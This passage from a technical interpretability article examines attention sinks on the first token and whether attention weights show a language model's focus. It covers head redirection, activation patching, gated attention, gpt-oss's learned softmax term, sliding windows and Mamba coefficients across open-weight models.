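Yan and Jia also found that when they blocked the last token from attending to itself, the late feed-forward networks supported the answers more strongly. An attention link may therefore contribute to the answer even if blocking it has little effect, because another part of the model can compensate.

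### Redirecting attention at the last prompt position

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, came closer to the measurement discussed here, because they scored only the first reply token, predicted at the end of a prompt in each model's chat format. The prompt listed ten labeled words. In some runs, they added a vector to the model's internal state at one of the words, without changing the text. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none".

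One or two heads in a single layer were important for choosing the position. When the researchers altered a word, these heads gave more attention to the token just after it, not to the word itself. Someone who treats the most attended token as the model's focus would be off by one token.

The researchers then altered one word but forced these heads to put all their weight on the token after a different word. Averaged over six ways of labeling the words, the models answered as follows:

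| Model | Position the heads were sent to | Position really altered | Another position | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36% | 28% | 6% | 31% |

This is strong evidence that attention at the last prompt position can determine the first reply token. But setting a weight to exactly 1 is an extreme intervention. Qwen and Llama named the redirected position more often than they had named the correct one without the intervention (54% and 44%), so the redirection percentages probably overstate what these heads do with their ordinary weights.

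Another 32 heads in earlier layers affected whether Qwen reported any position. Zou and colleagues set those heads to their outputs from an unaltered run, and the position-choosing heads to their outputs from an altered run. Qwen then answered "none" in 76% of trials, compared with 38% in ordinary altered runs, so attention to the right position wasn't enough for the model to name it.

### Attended to, influential, or the focus

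A high weight on a token could support three different claims. Suppose a head at the last prompt position gives the im_start marker a weight of 0.90.

The weakest claim is that the head attended to the marker. The weight proves this by itself, for that head and that prompt.

A stronger claim is that the marker changed the output. Testing this requires an experiment that compares the marker with a specific alternative, because a token can change the output relative to one alternative but not another. For example, the model might fail with no token at position 0 but still give the same reply with a different token there.

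The strongest claim is that the model was "focused" on the marker. "Focused" has no agreed definition for a language model, but a reasonable minimum is that the reply depends more on the token's content than on the content of other tokens. A researcher could test this by changing the token's content and checking whether the reply changes to match, as it would if someone replaced "star" with "heart" in the question about panels.

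Attention weights don't always show what determined the answer. In Gandikota and colleagues' study, the shape word determined the answer with almost no need for direct attention from the last position. Correct attention also didn't guarantee a correct answer. The model sometimes misread a letter, such as taking a Q for an O, and in 97.6% of these errors the heads known to attend to the relevant part of an image were attending to the correct panel.

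The im_start marker at position 0 of a Qwen prompt is a poor candidate for focus in this sense because it is the same in every prompt.

### Blocking, patching and gradients

Researchers have three common ways to test whether a token influenced the output:

| Method | What the researcher does | What the result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocking | Sets chosen attention weights to zero | Whether the model needs that link | Other weights grow, and other routes can compensate |
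| Activation patching | Copies an internal vector from a run on another prompt | Whether that vector explains why the two outputs differ | Depends on the choice of the other prompt |
| Gradient attribution | Computes how the output would respond to a tiny change | Which links the output is most sensitive to at that point | Can be wrong about large changes |

Experiments that block an attention link need controls. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks a link that should matter and compares the effect with that of blocking a similar link that shouldn't. The choice of layers also matters. According to *VLA-Trace* (2026), if blocking a link in all layers does serious damage but blocking it in any short run of layers does little, the information probably travels through many layers rather than one bottleneck.

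Activation patching usually disturbs the model less, because the copied vector comes from a real prompt. Gandikota and colleagues used it on prompts that ended with the plain reply header, so the last prompt token was a line break, as in the cat example. They asked the model, in one of four languages, about a shape in an image, and copied the outputs of selected heads from the line break through the reply. Copying 32 heads from a run with a different image and language made the model name the other image's shape in 82.0% of cases, still in the original language. Copying a different group of 16 heads changed the language in 95.3% of cases but not the shape, and copying random heads changed neither.

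The 32 heads were chosen by patching. In the panel task, they were compared with 100 heads that an earlier study had chosen by where the heads attended. When the image content read by the selected heads was replaced with content from another run, the answer changed to the other image's letter in 93.7% of cases for the 32 heads and 50.0% for the 100. Most of the 32 were also among the 100, so attention was a decent guide to which heads mattered, but patching identified them more precisely.

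Patching the vector of the im_start marker at position 0 from one Qwen prompt into another with the same template changes nothing, because the vector is identical in both. Patching a head's whole output at the last prompt position would still include any difference in the head's attention weight on the marker.

Gradients show why blocking the same token could nevertheless have a large effect. *WISH* (2026) derives an approximation for the effect of blocking on a token's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. Let $a_r$ be the weight on the first role token, $g_r$ the rate at which the logit rises with that weight, and $\bar g$ the average rate for the other tokens, weighted by their attention. For a single blocked token, the formula reduces to

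$$\text{logit before blocking}-\text{logit after}\approx a_r g_r-a_r\bar g .$$

Blocking the token removes its contribution, $a_r g_r$, and adds $a_r\bar g$ because the other tokens receive the freed weight.

If the first role token has a value vector near zero, $g_r$ is also near zero. With $a_r=0.9$, $g_r=0$ and $\bar g=2$, the token contributes 0 to the logit, but blocking it raises the logit by about 1.8, entirely because the other tokens get more weight. The approximation is also least reliable here, because it uses the slope at the original weights to predict the effect of moving 90% of the attention.

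### Why deleting the first token is the wrong test

Deleting the first token might change the reply even if that token held no information about the greeting. In the two-layer example, position 0 holds none, but blocking position 21's link to it would raise the information about the greeting from 0.084 to 0.84 units, which might change the reply a great deal.

Deleting the token makes a similar change at every later position and in every head that used it as a sink. The resulting damage to Llama-2 therefore doesn't measure how much the token contributed to a particular answer.

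More limited interventions can overshoot too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) blocked the links through which models read a value shown in the prompt. In one case, blocking them had 3.41 times the effect of showing the value, so it must have disrupted something else as well. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) avoids some of this damage when switching off an attention module. It blocks attention to every token except the first and the current one, which leaves the sink in place and keeps the model working reasonably well.

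Deleting im_start from a Qwen prompt would also move the word "system" to position 0, where it would probably become the new sink. The test would then compare two sinks in a prompt with a broken template. A better test would leave the token in place and remove only its contribution $a_r v_r$ to the heads at the last prompt position, without rescaling the other weights. The change in the first reply token's probability would measure what the role token's value vector directly added at that step. That change would probably be small for heads where the vector is short. Nobody appears to have run this test on a first role token.

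## What models built without the sink show

Removing the first token from a trained model can break it, because training made its heads depend on a sink. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from the start with another way to reduce a head's output. If that model gives the first token little attention and still uses its prompt just as well, models don't need that attention to focus on the prompt. Several open-weight model families now use such designs, which makes first-token measurements harder to compare between models.

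### Gated attention

Gated attention multiplies each head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1 before the layer combines the heads. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested it in more than 30 variants, and Alibaba then used it in Qwen3-Next. If $z_i$ is a head's output at position $i$ and $x_i$ is the rescaled vector that enters the layer there, the gated output is

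$$z_i'=g_i\odot z_i,\qquad g_i=\sigma(W x_i),$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A simpler version uses one number for the whole head.

The softmax is unchanged, so the weights still sum to 1. But a head that isn't needed can now set its gate to, say, 0.02, so it hardly matters where its attention goes. To shrink its output as much without a gate, it would have to put 98% of its weight on a first token with a value vector of zero. The gate also depends only on the vector at the current position, so adding irrelevant text to the prompt doesn't directly open it, whereas it does directly open the implicit gate in ordinary attention.

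Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and measured attention on ordinary text:

| Version | First token's share of attention | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate gate for each entry of the output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
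| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

In one layer, the first token's share of attention fell from 83% to 4%. The gates in the best version averaged only 0.116, so heads still contributed little much of the time.

Extra parameters don't explain the better scores. A model that used the same number of added parameters for more heads had a perplexity of 5.953 and an MMLU score of 58.45. But losing the sink doesn't fully explain the improvement. The version in the last row kept almost all of its first-token attention and still got nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets the layer compute things that two matrices in a row can't.

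RULER, a test of finding and using information in long prompts, is more relevant to focus. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the gated model did about as well as the ordinary one, scoring 79.8 against 79.5. After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model did far better, scoring 58.8 against 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the change in position encoding that the extension requires, but they don't have a full theory of why.

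In a closer comparison, Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They gave the ordinary model extra feed-forward parameters to match the number added by the gate. They also built a model with a stronger sink by reserving 32 of each layer's dimensions for position 0 alone.

| Model | Sink rate | Average of five tests | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 61.58 | 49.37 |
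| Gated | 2.4% | 61.56 | 51.64 |
| Dimensions reserved for position 0 | over 90% | 61.90 | 49.74 |

The gated and ordinary models tied except on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the gated model led by about two points. The reported averages leave out LAMBADA. In separate, shorter training runs of 20 billion tokens, the gated model finished about two points ahead on the five-test average. Peng and colleagues think this comparison was somewhat unfair because the ordinary model's sink hadn't finished forming. In those runs, a model with 16 reserved dimensions did about as well as the gated one.

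A model with almost no sinks and a model with more sinks than usual can perform about equally well. This is some of the best evidence that attention to the first token isn't part of how a model focuses on its prompt. It also fits the idle-head account, since attending to the first token is only one way to reduce a head's output. Fu and colleagues found that many heads in Qwen3-Next have gates that stay nearly closed, so the model still has idle heads. None of these experiments used a chat template or isolated the last prompt position.

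### A learned term in the softmax

OpenAI took a different approach in gpt-oss, its open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, which allows it to attend to nothing. Calling this number $b$, the weights become

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m=0}^{i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{i}a_{ij}=1-\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m=0}^{i}e^{s_{im}}}<1 .$$

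The fraction subtracted from 1 is the learned term's share. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, gpt-oss discards this share and doesn't rescale the rest. If $b=7$ and all 101 tokens in a prompt score 0, the visible weights add up to 0.08, and the first token gets less than 0.001.

The software check that position 0 gives itself a weight of exactly 1 doesn't work for gpt-oss, where that weight is less than 1 even when the code is correct.

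Researchers disagree about whether the learned term removes the first-token sink. Fu and colleagues plotted attention maps for 2,000-token samples and saw no sink in gpt-oss. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) measured gpt-oss-20b layer by layer and found sinks at the BOS token, mainly in the middle layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when the same kind of term was added to another model, it absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the term out of its final design, partly for this reason.

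The learned term probably weakens the sink without eliminating it, since a few attention maps can easily miss heads that a layer-by-layer measurement would catch. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests why some of the sink remains. The learned term has no value vector, so it can't supply the constant vector that some models get from their sinks, and gpt-oss may still get one from the first token. Nobody seems to have tested this by removing the constant vector.

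Any measurement at the last prompt position has to report the learned term's share. Suppose a gpt-oss head gives 0.6 to the learned term, 0.3 to the first token and 0.1 to everything else. Rescaling the weights on actual tokens to sum to 1 would raise the first token's share from 0.3 to 0.75. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head is about as idle as a Llama head that gives the first token 0.9.

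### Sliding windows and hybrid models

The layers of gpt-oss alternate between full attention and a window of 128 tokens. In a windowed layer, the last prompt position can attend to the first role token only if $n-r\le128$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $r$ is the role token's position. The 22-token cat prompt fits within the window. In a 1,000-token prompt, the first role token's weight is exactly zero in half of the layers.

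This can look like a change in focus. If a head in every layer gave the first token 0.6 of its attention in a short prompt, and half the layers could no longer reach that token in a long one, the average over layers would drop to 0.3 even though the full-attention layers hadn't changed. The sink scores for gpt-oss-20b do rise and fall from layer to layer, which *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* attributes to the windows.

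Peng and colleagues cite a similar pattern in other models that mix full-attention and windowed layers, with a first-token sink only in the full-attention layers. If a windowed layer has neither a gate nor a learned term, its attention weights still have to sum to 1, so its idle heads must have little effect for some other reason. Peng and colleagues leave finding that reason to future work.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another hybrid, has even fewer layers to measure. Gupta and Tembey could read full attention only in every fourth layer, ten in all. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3.6 among the gated models, so the first token probably gets a small share of attention even in those ten layers. Yet Attention Tracker detected successful attacks even better in this model than in Gemma 4. Researchers can evidently learn something from attention about what a model will do, even in a design meant to remove the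 first-token sink, although Gupta and Tembey didn't measure how much of the sink was left.

### First-token attraction without softmax

In November 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues reported a sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without softmax attention (*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*). If sinks come from the softmax, such a model shouldn't have one. Mamba is a state-space model. It reads a text in order and updates a running summary at each token, instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones.

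The output of such a layer can still be written as a sum over earlier tokens. For one channel (one of the 4,096 entries that the layer processes separately), it is

$$y_i=\sum_{j=0}^{i}c_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad c_{ij}=m_{ij}\,\Delta_j\,\exp\!\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\Big).$$

Here $x_j$ is the channel's input at position $j$, $m_{ij}$ measures how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match, $\Delta_j$ is a positive step size that depends on token $j$, and $a$ is a positive decay rate. The coefficients $c_{ij}$ act as attention weights, but they can be negative and don't have to sum to 1.

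Nguyen and colleagues computed these coefficients for 170 texts of 16 tokens, in 200 channels per layer. They counted a channel as a sink if the first token's average coefficient was above 0.3. The share of such channels rose with depth, and the first token scored highest of all positions.

The 0.3 threshold means something different in Mamba than in a transformer, where a weight of 0.3 is 30% of a fixed total. Mamba's coefficients have no fixed total, so a channel whose coefficients were all 5 would pass the threshold at every position. The published attention maps don't solve this problem, because the researchers put the coefficients through a softmax before plotting them, which forces them to sum to 1 and exaggerates the largest.

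The texts were also only 16 tokens long. The exponential in the formula shrinks a token's coefficient with every token that follows. If each later token shrinks it by 10%, the first token's coefficient falls to 21% of its original value after 15 more tokens and to almost zero after 1,000. Mamba can learn much slower decay, but such a short test can't show whether the effect persists in a prompt of realistic length.

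Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified, continuous version of Mamba, the vectors of almost all later tokens converge on the first token's direction or its exact opposite. At a transformer's sink, by contrast, the first token's vector stays unlike the others, and heads can attend to it without taking in much of its content. A large coefficient on the first token in Mamba could instead mean that its content is spreading to the other tokens. Measuring the length of the first token's contribution, $c_{i0}x_0$, across all channels would help distinguish this spreading from a sink.

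The Mamba result is therefore weak evidence against the softmax explanation. It suggests that a first token can become influential in more than one way, which is compatible with that explanation. Models with gated attention provide better evidence about softmax. Their attention weights still sum to 1, but they have almost no sinks, so the sum-to-one rule seems to produce sinks mainly when a head has no other way to shrink its output.

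### Comparing current open-weight models

Most of the measurements of first-token attention come from Llama 3, Qwen3 and older models, which use ordinary softmax attention. Newer families differ in what a researcher can compute:

| Family | Design | Can the first role token's share be computed? | Is it comparable with older models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Qwen3 | Ordinary softmax | Yes, in every layer | Yes |
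| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 | Gated attention | Yes, but only in the full-attention layers (10 of 40 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | Only together with the gate values |
| gpt-oss | Learned softmax term, alternating windows | Yes, but it is zero in windowed layers for long prompts | In full-attention layers, with the learned term's share reported too |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Learned softmax term | Yes, wherever each token keeps its own key | Only with the learned term's share reported too |
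| MiniMax's sparse attention | Softmax over selected positions | Yes, but it is zero when the layer doesn't select the token | Only where the layer selects it |
| Gemma 4 | Softmax weights readable in all 30 layers of the 26B model | Yes, at position 1 | Yes, after checking for windows |
| Falcon-Mamba | No softmax attention | No, only unnormalized coefficients | No |

The designs listed for Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and DeepSeek follow Fu and colleagues' classification. That classification doesn't include Kimi or GLM, two other large open-weight families, so a researcher would have to check those models' configurations first.

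Even where the first token's share of attention can be computed, a low share no longer suggests that a head passes on much from the other tokens. Suppose a Llama head gives the first token 0.90 of its weight, and a Qwen3.6 head gives it 0.05 but has a gate of 0.02. If the first token's value vector is near zero in both heads, nearly all of each head's output comes from the other tokens, whose total weight is 0.10 in the Llama head and 0.019 in the Qwen head after gating. Someone who compared only the attention weights would wrongly conclude that the Qwen head was taking in far more of the prompt. Comparing the length of each head's final output with that of other heads in its layer would avoid this mistake, and works for all of the softmax designs in the table.
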